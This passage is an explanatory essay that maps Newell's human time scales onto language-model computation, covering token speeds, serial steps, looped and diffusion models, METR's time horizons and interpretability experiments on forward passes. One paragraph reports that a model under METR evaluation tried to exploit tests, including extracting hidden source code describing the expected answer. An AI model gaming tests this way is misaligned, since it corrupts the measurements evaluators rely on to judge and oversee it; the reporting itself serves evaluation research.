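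Companies usually serve many people at once, and they can batch requests so that a single pass reads the weights once and produces the next token for each request. When Vellaisamy and colleagues went from one request to 16, total output rose from 53 to 634 tokens per second, while each request took only 1.3 times as long. Chen found that going from one request to four raised the time per pass from 11.8 to 14.8 milliseconds.

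Advertised speeds are easy to misread because they can combine the tokens produced for many requests. A system that produces 634 tokens per second across 16 requests gives each user a token about every 25 milliseconds, not every 1.6 milliseconds. The 25 milliseconds is the figure to compare with Newell's table, because each token in a text has to wait for the one before it. According to *WaferLLM*, buying more chips mainly helps a company serve more people. Splitting one model across several chips increases the bandwidth, but the chips then have to spend time communicating.

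Speculative decoding speeds up a single request. A forward pass can compute the probabilities for many positions at once, as it does for a prompt, provided that the tokens are already there. A small, fast model therefore drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Suppose that the small model gave a drafted token probability *q* and the large model gives it *p*. The software keeps the token with probability

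min(1, *p* ÷ *q*)

and discards everything after the first rejection. It then draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave too little probability. The adjustment is exact, so the finished text has the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

If the software keeps each drafted token with probability *a* and the draft has *k* tokens, the average number of tokens per pass of the large model is

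(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) ÷ (1 − *a*)

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The pass also produces one token from the large model, which either replaces the first rejected token or follows the last drafted one if all are kept. With four drafted tokens and an 80% chance of keeping each, a pass yields 3.4 tokens on average. If drafting takes 1 millisecond per token and checking all four takes 21 milliseconds, the average time per token is about 7.4 milliseconds. One pass and one token are therefore different steps, even though they often take the same time.

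### Tool calls, agent episodes and training runs

How long a tool call takes depends on the tool. Opening a small file can take milliseconds, running a full set of software tests may take minutes, and getting an answer from a colleague may take days.

Suppose an agent corrects the memo page one error at a time. For each error, the 70-billion-weight model writes 80 tokens of reasoning and commands, which takes about 1.7 seconds on an H100. If the editing program takes another 0.3 seconds, each correction takes about 2 seconds, compared with the 13.2 seconds people needed.

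In a longer episode, the agent might run 300 rounds, each with 500 tokens of text and a 10-second tool call. That would take about 1 hour and 40 minutes on the H100 and just under an hour on Rubin. Rubin's memory is more than six times as fast, but the tool calls take the same time on both. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026), a paper on reasoning over time, similarly concludes that agents will still need to get information from their surroundings and from people as computation gets cheaper.

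A training run is the longest step. For each token of training text, the model makes a forward pass, and then a backward pass computes how to change each weight. The forward pass takes about two calculations per weight and the backward pass about four, for a total of about six per token. If a company trained the 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion calculations per second, the run would last about 18 days. Larger runs can take months.

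### Earlier uses of Newell's bands

*Exploring the Frontiers of LLMs in Psychological Applications* (Ke, Tong and colleagues, 2024) reviews 47 studies to examine what psychologists can do with language models, and uses Newell's time scales to organise the topics. These run from cognitive and behavioural psychology at the short end to social and cultural psychology at the long end. The time scales are those of human behaviour, so an experiment on decision-making belongs with the cognitive topics however quickly the model answers.

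Ke and colleagues also set different boundaries from Newell's. Their biological level runs up to one second and their cognitive level from one second to one minute, so Newell's deliberate act, at a tenth of a second, would fall in the biological level. This difference would matter a great deal for deciding where deliberation starts, though it matters little for sorting topics in psychology.

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) studies whether language models can keep track of time. Its hypothesis is that models treat tokens as units of time and infer from the amount of text how much time has passed in the world. The researchers tested this by giving models two conversations and asking which response had taken longer to generate. They relate tokens to real time in seconds per token, which the memory formula estimates at 0.021 for the example model on the H100.

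### Matching the steps by duration and by function

The table below pairs the steps with Newell's rows in two ways, neither of them Newell's own. The middle column follows from the lower limits for the 70-billion-weight model on an H100. The last column is a judgement about which step does a similar job, and some of its entries are disputable.

| Newell's row | Step of similar duration | Step with a similar function |
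|---|---|---|
| Organelle, 100 microseconds | One layer | None |
| Neuron, 1 millisecond | A few layers | One artificial neuron, which a kernel computes along with many others |
| Neural circuit, 10 milliseconds | One forward pass or token | One layer |
| Deliberate act, 100 milliseconds | About 5 tokens | Perhaps the choice of one token |
| Operations, 1 second | A sentence or two | A short command |
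| Unit task, 10 seconds | About 500 tokens | One correction, including the check |
| Task, minutes to hours | A long chain of thought or an agent episode | A chain of thought or an agent episode |
| Social band, days to months | A very long agent episode or a training run | Several agents or people working together |

The last column matches a layer with the neural circuit because Newell thought a circuit could reach one piece of stored information in 10 milliseconds, and attention does something comparable when it brings in information from earlier tokens. Choosing a token is a candidate for the deliberate act because it is the first point at which the system commits to something that later steps must build on. But it may fail the tests for a deliberate act, and a longer stretch of text may be a better candidate.

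The two columns differ most clearly at the single token. It takes about as long as a neural circuit, which puts it in the biological band, but its function might put it one row higher, in the cognitive band. If so, the model's cognitive band starts at a duration about five times shorter than a person's on the H100 and about thirty times shorter on Rubin. The steps above it would also be short for their rows. In the memo example, a unit task took the agent 2 seconds instead of 13.

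The columns show largely similar times for tasks that last minutes or hours, because much of that time goes to tools and people, whose speed does not depend on the chip. For example, an agent has to wait as long as a person would for a slow test program to finish.

A training run of 18 days falls in Newell's social band by duration, but nothing about it is social in his sense. Its nearest human counterpart is years of learning and practice, which Newell would have counted as preparation. His table has no row for how people become able to do the things it lists.

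The middle column also changes with the hardware. On Rubin, a 30-token sentence moves from the operations row to the deliberate act row, and a 5,000-token chain of thought moves from the minutes row to the unit task row. The model would compute the same thing in the same order, and the last column would not change. Newell could infer a level from a duration because human neurons all work at roughly the same speed. A company can move a language model's step by a row just by buying a new chip, which is a reason to doubt that seconds are the right measure.

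## What the scale should count: seconds, serial steps or human working time

If seconds are an unreliable measure for a language model, the obvious alternative is to count its processing steps, which in people increase with duration. Organisations that test AI systems also use a third measure, the time a skilled person would need for the same task.

### The same computation at different speeds

Suppose the example model with 70 billion weights rewrites the memo page. At the H100 chip's memory bandwidth limit, the 700 tokens take about 15 seconds, which falls in Newell's unit-task row. We can alter this duration in three ways without changing the model.

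On a chip ten times as fast, the page would take 1.5 seconds and move to the operations row. If the software used the same random numbers to pick tokens, the text would be the same. (In practice, two chips may round numbers differently, which occasionally tips a near-tie between two tokens.)

Suppose the operator saves the model's stored results halfway through a page, switches the machine off and restarts it eight hours later. The pause doesn't change the next token. Measured by elapsed time, the job now falls in the hours row of Newell's table, though the chip was idle for nearly all of those hours.

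Finally, the chip could cycle through this request and a hundred others, doing one forward pass for each in turn. The page would then take about 25 minutes. Serving software usually batches requests instead, which slows each one much less, but the text would be the same either way.

Counting only the seconds the chip spends on the page would give 15 seconds in both the overnight-pause and shared-chip cases. It would not help with the faster chip, which shortens the working time itself. People also differ in speed, and children's processing speeds up as their brains mature, but no adult thinks a thousand times faster than another.

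### Is real time part of thinking?

These thought experiments assume that a computation stays the same when its timing changes. Timothy van Gelder and Robert Port disputed this assumption for human thinking in 1995. They were dynamicists, researchers who describe the mind as a dynamical system, a set of quantities that change continuously according to a rule such as a differential equation. They objected that theories of the mind as a symbol-processing program leave out real time.

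Weiskopf, in *The Place of Time in Cognition*, explains their case with an experiment by the neuroscientist Scott Kelso. People moved both index fingers back and forth in time with a metronome. At slow rates they could move the fingers either in step or in opposition. Above a certain rate, one pattern suddenly replaced the other. Kelso's model predicts the switch from the rate of movement, without representing any instruction to switch. A theory that specifies only the order of states would miss the cause. The Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, is such a theory, because its states follow a fixed order but have no defined duration.

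Weiskopf finds two possible claims in the dynamicists' slogan that cognitive processes "always unfold in real time". One is that a thinking system is in a different cognitive state at practically every instant. Van Gelder and Port gave the example of a tennis player, who has to respond to a continuously moving ball. Weiskopf replies that the player only has to distinguish the ball's positions well enough to hit it, and that making too many distinctions might overload her. Her brain changes physically every millisecond, but that does not mean each change is a change in what she thinks. Nerves also send signals over long distances as all-or-nothing pulses, which would be an odd way to transmit continuously varying information.

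The other claim is that the timing of events matters to how the system works. Weiskopf accepts this about people, since a listener has to make sense of one sentence before the next arrives, but he denies that the theory itself must therefore contain durations. Researchers can take a step-by-step model and add assumptions about how long each basic step takes. Dynamicists complain that researchers could choose these times to fit any data. Weiskopf answers that other tasks and the speed of neurons can constrain the choice. He adds that Decision Field Theory, a model of choice that van Gelder praised, has the same weakness, because its developers set the time needed to compare one pair of expected consequences by fitting it to the data.

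He treats Newell's argument from the speed of neurons in the same way. Newell used time to rule out theories of how the mind works, but the remaining theories do not need to mention seconds. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn similarly held that dividing 256 by 16, as a kind of mental act, has no duration. Each instance takes some time, but different physical systems could do it at different speeds.

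Weiskopf is convincing on the claim about instants. The disagreement over timing is partly about what a theory of cognition is for. Dynamicists want to predict one person's movements in detail, while Weiskopf wants generalisations that cover many people and perhaps other kinds of mind. He warns that equations fitted to one individual would be little better than "mathematical biography".

The question is easier for a language model than for a brain, because engineers design chips so that the result does not depend on exact timing. Weiskopf mentions a suggestion by the philosopher Andy Clark that rhythms in the brain might themselves carry information. If Clark is right, slowing down one region but not the others could change what a person thinks. But if the whole brain sped up tenfold, the rhythms would keep their proportions to one another, and only their relation to the outside world would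 change.

### When the surroundings set the pace

The outside world matters a great deal if it won't wait. The number of steps that a system can take before it has to respond is

steps available = time allowed ÷ time per step

Suppose a language model answers a telephone line and callers hang up after two seconds of silence. The model can generate about 95 tokens of reasoning on an H100 before it must start its reply, and about 625 on NVIDIA's Rubin chip. With the same weights, it can therefore work through harder questions on Rubin and give better answers. Doing the same reasoning on the H100 would take longer than callers will wait.

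If someone edited a memo while the model working on it was paused overnight, the model would resume with the old version in its context and correct text that nobody uses any more. An agent that shares a chip with a hundred others might read a warning about a full disk half an hour too late.

Seconds are therefore the right measure for anything that involves both the system and its surroundings, such as whether an answer will arrive in time or whether a person can keep up with the system. At Rubin's limit, the model rewrites a page in about two seconds, far too quickly for anyone to read along and object.

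### Layers times tokens

A serial step is an operation that can't start until the previous one has finished. In an ordinary language model, both layers and new tokens have to wait their turn, so the longest chain of dependent steps is

serial steps = layers × tokens written

An 80-layer model takes 56,000 serial steps to write a 700-token page and 400,000 to write a 5,000-token chain of thought. Reading adds very little because one pass covers the whole prompt, so a 700-token page takes the same 80 steps to read as a seven-token sentence.

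The number of serial steps stays the same when the chip is faster, when the operator pauses it, and when other requests share it. If we count a layer as one step of a neural circuit, one forward pass of 80 layers takes about as many steps as a human response of 0.8 seconds. That puts the pass in the cognitive band of Newell's table, a little above the deliberate act, whereas its duration would put it in the biological band, with the neural circuit.

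The comparison depends on counting each layer as one step. A layer consists of about ten kernels, so counting kernels instead would give about 800 steps per pass and move the pass up another row. Mallon's objection that a step can be any size also applies here. Serial steps are safer for comparing two runs of one model than for comparing a model with a brain.

The count also doesn't distinguish steps within a pass from steps across passes. Information can reach later tokens through attention or through the text the model writes. Attention reads the stored results for earlier tokens, which are long lists of numbers, but each layer can read only what the layers below it produced. A calculation that travels this way climbs at least one layer each time, so it runs out of layers after 80 steps. A longer chain of reasoning has to pass through the text at some point, and each token can carry at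 most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The model can still go back to the stored results at each new token.

The number of serial steps depends on the procedure the software follows as well as on the model, though not on how fast the chip runs. In the earlier example of speculative decoding, a small model drafted four tokens at a time and each pass of the large model yielded 3.4 tokens on average, so the page would need about 206 rounds. If the small model has 20 layers, each round takes 4 × 20 serial steps to draft and 80 to check, for a total of about 33,000 instead of 56,000. The finished text has the same probabilities as if the large model had generated it alone.

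### Networks that repeat their layers

Some networks no longer have a fixed number of layers per token. A looped model applies the same block of layers again and again before it produces a token:

*H*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*H*(*t*))

*H* is the set of number lists for all the tokens, and *f* is the repeated block. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping and colleagues described a model of this kind that they had trained, Huginn, which has 3.5 billion weights and learned from 800 billion tokens of text. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a later paper on looped models, Huginn does better on reasoning tests when it runs for up to 50 loops, which gives it as much computation per token as a model with 50 billion weights. This doesn't mean that Huginn performs as well as a model of that size.

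Geiping and colleagues also found that some inputs need fewer loops than others before the numbers stop changing much, and that the block reaches the same result from different starting points. They trained only one model at this scale and called it a proof of concept.

We can still count serial steps in such a model. Suppose the block has four layers, with two ordinary layers before it and two after. One loop then takes 8 steps per token, and 50 loops take 204. Each extra loop adds the time of one more pass through the block, and the usual software stores separate results for every layer in every loop. At 4 kilobytes per layer and token, a context of 10,000 tokens would need about 160 megabytes for the block with one loop and 8 gigabytes with 50.

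*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a similar network for problems that combine several simpler ones. One part turns the input into an initial set of numbers, a shared core refines them for *T* steps, and a final part produces the answer. Users can raise *T* after training without adding weights or making the text longer. The Universal Transformer (2019) also repeated its layers, and it learned when to stop through training that penalized each extra step.

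The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the start-up Sapient Intelligence published in 2025, has two repeating modules that run at different rates, an idea taken from the brain's fast and slow rhythms. In each cycle, a fast module of four layers runs twice, then a slow module of four layers runs once. Two cycles make 24 layers in sequence. The system can feed its result back in for up to 16 passes, for a total of 384 layers. "Fast" here means only that one module updates more often than the other, which would be true on a chip of any speed.

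Sapient Intelligence reported that the model, with only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training examples, solved about 40% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, measured 32% on puzzles it had kept private. When its staff replaced the two modules with an ordinary network of similar size, the score barely changed. When they reduced the number of times the system reprocessed its own answer, the score fell considerably. The extra serial steps evidently helped, while the arrangement into a fast and a slow clock did not matter much. This evidence comes from one small model on one kind of puzzle, but it bears on the question because the designers had expected the time scales to matter.

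### Vectors in place of words, and many words at once

Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues published in 2024, adds steps between the question and the answer without writing any text. The model feeds the list of numbers from its last layer back in as the next input, instead of using it to choose a token. Hao and colleagues first trained a small model, GPT-2, to write out its reasoning, then replaced the written steps with these "continuous thoughts" a few at a time.

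Coconut solved about 34% of a set of school mathematics problems in a third as many steps as the same model with written reasoning, which solved about 43%. On a logic task that required planning ahead, Coconut scored 97% and written reasoning scored 78%. Serial steps still equal layers times passes, but the passes no longer correspond to readable tokens, and the limit of 17 bits per step is gone.

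*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* lists Coconut together with pause tokens, which are filler tokens that give a model extra computation before it answers. Both methods add positions to the context, but only Coconut adds serial steps. The filler tokens are known in advance, so the model can process all of them in one pass. Each of Coconut's vectors depends on the one before it, so a hundred vectors add a hundred passes.

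Diffusion language models are the ones whose number of serial steps depends least on the number of tokens. They start with a row of blanks and predict all of them in one pass, then fill in the words with the highest probabilities and run again with these in place. Some versions can also replace a word that an earlier pass chose. If a model with 80 layers fills in our 700-token page in 100 passes, it takes 8,000 serial steps, a seventh of what it would take to write the page one token at a time.

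Nie and colleagues trained a diffusion language model with 8 billion weights in 2025, and it performed about as well as an ordinary model of the same size on many standard tests. The same year, Inception Labs, which sells diffusion models, reported that its coding models generated more than 1,000 tokens per second on an H100.

The number of passes cannot shrink indefinitely, because the model chooses the words in each pass independently of each other. If a letter could begin equally well with "Good morning" or "Dear colleagues", a model that fills in both words at once may produce "Dear morning". Choosing one word first and using it to choose the other avoids this mistake but requires another pass. The minimum number of serial steps therefore depends on how strongly the parts of the answer constrain one another.

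| Design | Serial steps, counted in layers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | Layers × tokens written |
| Speculative decoding | Rounds × (large model's layers + draft length × small model's layers) |
| Looped model | Tokens written × (outer layers + loops × layers in the block) |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Up to 384 for a whole answer |
| Coconut | Layers × (vectors fed back + tokens written) |
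| Diffusion model | Layers × passes over the text |

Counting serial steps therefore works for all these designs, as long as one counts layers in sequence and not tokens. It is the best of the three measures for questions about how long a chain of reasoning could be, but it gives only an upper limit. An 80-layer model that writes "the" ten thousand times takes 800,000 serial steps without reasoning about anything. To find out whether the steps contribute to an answer, researchers have to remove or change some of them and see whether the answer changes.

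### How METR measures human working time

The research organisation METR measures an AI system by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the system completes with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

The tasks are self-contained, come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have results that a program can check. For most of them, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another four hours, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half.

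METR then gives the AI model tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Finally, METR fits a curve for the probability of success. One can write the curve as

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The probability is one half when *t* equals *h*.

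OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). These two figures imply that *b* is about 0.8. With that value, the curve gives GPT-5 about a 27% chance of success on an eight-hour task and a 99% chance only on tasks of about half a minute.

We should not take that last figure seriously. METR (2026) explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very varied tasks of each length, with almost no errors in them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach 99%. Even the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because the fitted curve has only two parameters. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the curve flattens and the model's 80% horizon can fall.

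A 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks is an average, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest horizons and how far to trust them

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time horizon estimates for several models. The estimate for GPT-5 is higher than METR's earlier one because METR has since enlarged its set of tasks. The last column compares the horizons with the rows of Newell's table.

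| Model | 50% horizon | Nearest row of Newell's table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT | 30 seconds | Unit task |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | Minutes |
| o1 (2024) | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3 hours | Hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | Between hours and days |

The 12-hour figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January, when it introduced the larger task set, that the set contained relatively few tasks beyond the newest models. According to METR's note on its limits, the human times for most of the longer tasks are estimated rather than measured. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's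 Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. If the human times were all too high or too low by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to about 28 hours. Counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

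A tenfold increase in human time may also not always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for the AI systems hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens the comparison with Newell's rows, which are also tenfold steps.

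Cheating also complicates the measurement of time horizons. When OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more attempts to exploit the tests than in any public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

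*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's next round of evaluations. The round includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Progress remained exponential on some tasks, but models did worse on work that requires judgment. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

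### Benchmark tasks and real work

Figures from ordinary work are much lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. In October 2026, they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 13%. A curve like METR's drawn through the two October figures would cross 50% success at a task length of a little over two hours.

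In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. His first claim seems right. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs and that agents do worse on messy ones. The human times also come from people with no background in the project, and a researcher who knows the project would be faster.

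The claim about growth is harder to assess because the tasks in OpenAI's data were not fixed. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that employees may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If they handed over harder work each month, the success rate would rise more slowly than the models' ability. METR's fixed tasks avoid this problem, but they leave out much of what makes research hard.

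### Why a 12-hour horizon is not a 12-hour run

METR's horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the system runs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and need to look up less.

Suppose a task takes a skilled person 12 hours and an agent completes it in the 300 rounds of the earlier example, which took about 1 hour and 40 minutes on the H100 and just under an hour on Rubin. Measured in human working time, the task would count as 12 hours long in both cases.

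A long agent run can also contain little human work. An agent might watch a training run for 12 hours and restart it once after a crash, which a person with an alarm set could do with ten minutes of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models, so the length of an agent's run is a poor guide to how hard the task is.

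Running time also adds up across agents. OpenAI defines an "agent workday" as eight hours of continuous running, and the Russian report puts use at 5.7 such days per researcher per day, up from 0.5. That is nearly 46 hours of running a day, which is possible because more than two-thirds of the researchers had at least four agents working at once. The total does not show that one agent can do a 46-hour job.

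METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. It has in mind work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier repairs. The human hours in a time horizon are therefore meant to be serial hours, and long tasks of this kind should also require long chains of dependent steps from an AI system, whatever chip it uses.

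The horizon is most useful for tracking progress over several years and for judging roughly which jobs might be worth handing to an AI system. It is much less useful for locating deliberation on Newell's scale, because it describes what a system achieves over a set of tasks, not what happens during any one of them. One system might reach a 12-hour horizon by writing very long chains of thought, and another by looping its layers and writing almost nothing. Both would fall in the same row of Newell's table, although the steps in which they weighed their options could differ considerably in size.

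## Whether a single forward pass can deliberate

To find where a language model weighs its options, we have to look inside a run, and the natural place to start is the single forward pass that produces each token.

One can argue that a forward pass is a deliberate act in Newell's sense. A deliberate act fetches stored knowledge, applies it and ends in a commitment. In a forward pass, attention fetches information from elsewhere in the context, and the weights contribute what the model learned in training. A result from layer 20 can affect what layer 30 fetches. At the end, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next place in the text. If these properties make 100 milliseconds of brain activity a deliberate act, they should do the same for a pass that takes 3 milliseconds.

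The opposing view is that a forward pass resembles a neural circuit or a reflex. An 80-layer model applies all 80 layers to every input, whether it is finishing the phrase "Yours sincerely" or answering a question nobody has asked before, so it cannot spend longer on the harder case. The pass always ends in a set of probabilities, even if the model has nothing useful to base them on, and no further layers can correct them. The competition between tokens may then be only a formula that turns scores into probabilities.

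Both sides describe the design correctly but disagree about which parts matter. The design also doesn't show whether a trained model makes real use of the knowledge it could fetch, which has to be tested with experiments.

### Using knowledge from elsewhere

The access test is whether changing knowledge held elsewhere in the system can change the act. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continued with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first, then its capital, but the model might have skipped the first step if its training text contained a similar sentence.

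Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. So Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute network that approximates the original but uses 30 million "features". Few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers traced which features influenced the model's answer when it was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A shortcut that skipped Texas was also active.

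A trace in a substitute network is only a hypothesis about the real one, so "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tests the trace by intervening in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features made Claude name other state capitals, and suppressing the "capital" features made it name things that weren't capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, made it answer "Sacramento".

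This pass clearly meets the access test. It is less clear how often passes work this way, because the tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they published the successes.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran a similar test on more prompts and newer Anthropic models. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, translates the numbers inside a layer into words. For each layer ℓ they computed a matrix:

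*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) ÷ ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the list of numbers for token *t* at layer ℓ, and *h*(final, *t′*) is the list after the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand texts. The matrix describes how a small change in the middle of the model would typically change what the model goes on to write. Multiplying a layer's numbers by the matrix and scoring the result as if it came from the last layer gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce now or later.

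For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" component of the activations with an "ant" component and left the rest unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, swapping the intermediate step made the matching new answer the top prediction in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

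The pattern for "spider" might have contained a bit of "8", in which case the swap would prove little. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the animal took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, as we would expect if the model works out the animal first and the number of legs afterwards.

### Choosing between options

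The comparison test requires at least two options whose merits affect the outcome. Every forward pass scores every token, but a lookup table of common phrases would too, so scoring alone is not evidence that the options' merits affect the outcome.

Gurnee and colleagues showed a model a history of choices between A and B that ended in A. The prompt said the last outcome made the model either happy or sad, and asked it to consider repeating or switching and then reply with a single character. Although the prompt named both strategies, the lens showed mostly words like "repeat" inside the model after the happy outcome and words like "switch" after the sad one. When the researchers exchanged these internal patterns between the two prompts, the choice flipped in both directions.

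The model therefore had two options, and its choice depended on something it computed about them. The comparison is very easy, however, and a single if-then rule, "switch if sad", would produce the same behaviour.

A second experiment shows a pass settling on one reading of its input. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and added a blend of two country names, made by mixing the lists of numbers that represent them. In the early layers, the model's internal state changed smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way up the layers, it was close to one country or the other and switched abruptly when the proportions crossed a threshold. They found this across sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences.

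This commitment happens in the middle of a pass, long before the output, but it is about what the input means. A person's visual system does something similar with an ambiguous drawing. I would not count this kind of commitment as weighing one action against another. A single pass does less well on the comparison test than on the access test, because although some passes compare options, the clear examples are simple.

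### Routine and flexible passes

Much of what a language model does may not involve this kind of choice. Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-space, the set of patterns that the lens picks out, matters for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

Researchers gave a model eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, they replaced the model's internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and still detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

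A test with line lengths gave a similar result. A model continuing a text with regular line breaks broke its own lines at about the right place, and changing the character count in the J-space did not affect this. But when asked for the length of a line, the model answered 46, and after a swap that raised counts in the forties to the sixties, it answered 65.

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten strongest J-space patterns at each token, over a range of layers, and tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks. Performance hardly changed on sentiment classification, grammar judgments and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero under the heaviest suppression. Performance on translation, summarising and sonnet writing dropped well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. In its summary, Anthropic lists fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts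 among the abilities that don't need the J-space.

This resembles the division between automatic and controlled behaviour in people. Schneider and Shiffrin could tell the two apart by timing, because controlled search took longer. But in a language model, a routine pass and a flexible one go through the same layers and take the same time, so only interventions like these can distinguish them.

The lens finds only concepts that a single token can name, and it did poorly with small numbers in some tests. Anthropic's staff were studying their own company's models. An outside explainer, *J-Space*, reproduces a small example on an open model, which is reassuring about the method but doesn't test the larger claims.

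### Running out of layers

To pass the continuation test, a system must be able to spend more time on a hard case or withdraw a provisional choice. An ordinary forward pass fails because its number of layers is fixed, so it cannot add layers when a case is hard. Models that repeat their layers could pass if they had learned when to stop.

A forward pass can override its own intermediate results, within limits. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the expression "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 pushed towards writing "9". Other features, which indicated that the sum was only part of the problem, redirected the 9 into the multiplication, and the model wrote "27". This only slightly resembles reconsidering an answer, because the model never selected 9 and the pass ended after the same number of layers as always.

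The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a single pass can perform. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it answered correctly, and traced the values 21, 42 and 49 through the model. None appeared in the first third of the layers. The lens ranked 21 first about 71% of the way up, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last layers. If every dependent step took eight points, about seven would fit between 38% and 92% of the way up, where the lens finds this kind of content. This is a guess at the scale from one example.

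Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured the limit more carefully in *The Depth Ceiling*, using a path-finding puzzle. Several branches of equal length run out from a central point. The model gets the layout and the name of one branch's endpoint, and it must name the first point on the path there from the center. Because the branches look alike, the model has to trace the right one link by link, or do something equivalent. Lengthening the branches makes the puzzle harder.

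Xu and colleagues trained each model on one branch length at a time and corrected only its final answer. A small eight-layer model trained from scratch learned to look three steps ahead but failed at four, and adding layers did not help. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached five steps after extra training on the puzzle. GPT-5.4 reached seven, but the researchers could test it only with worked examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off.

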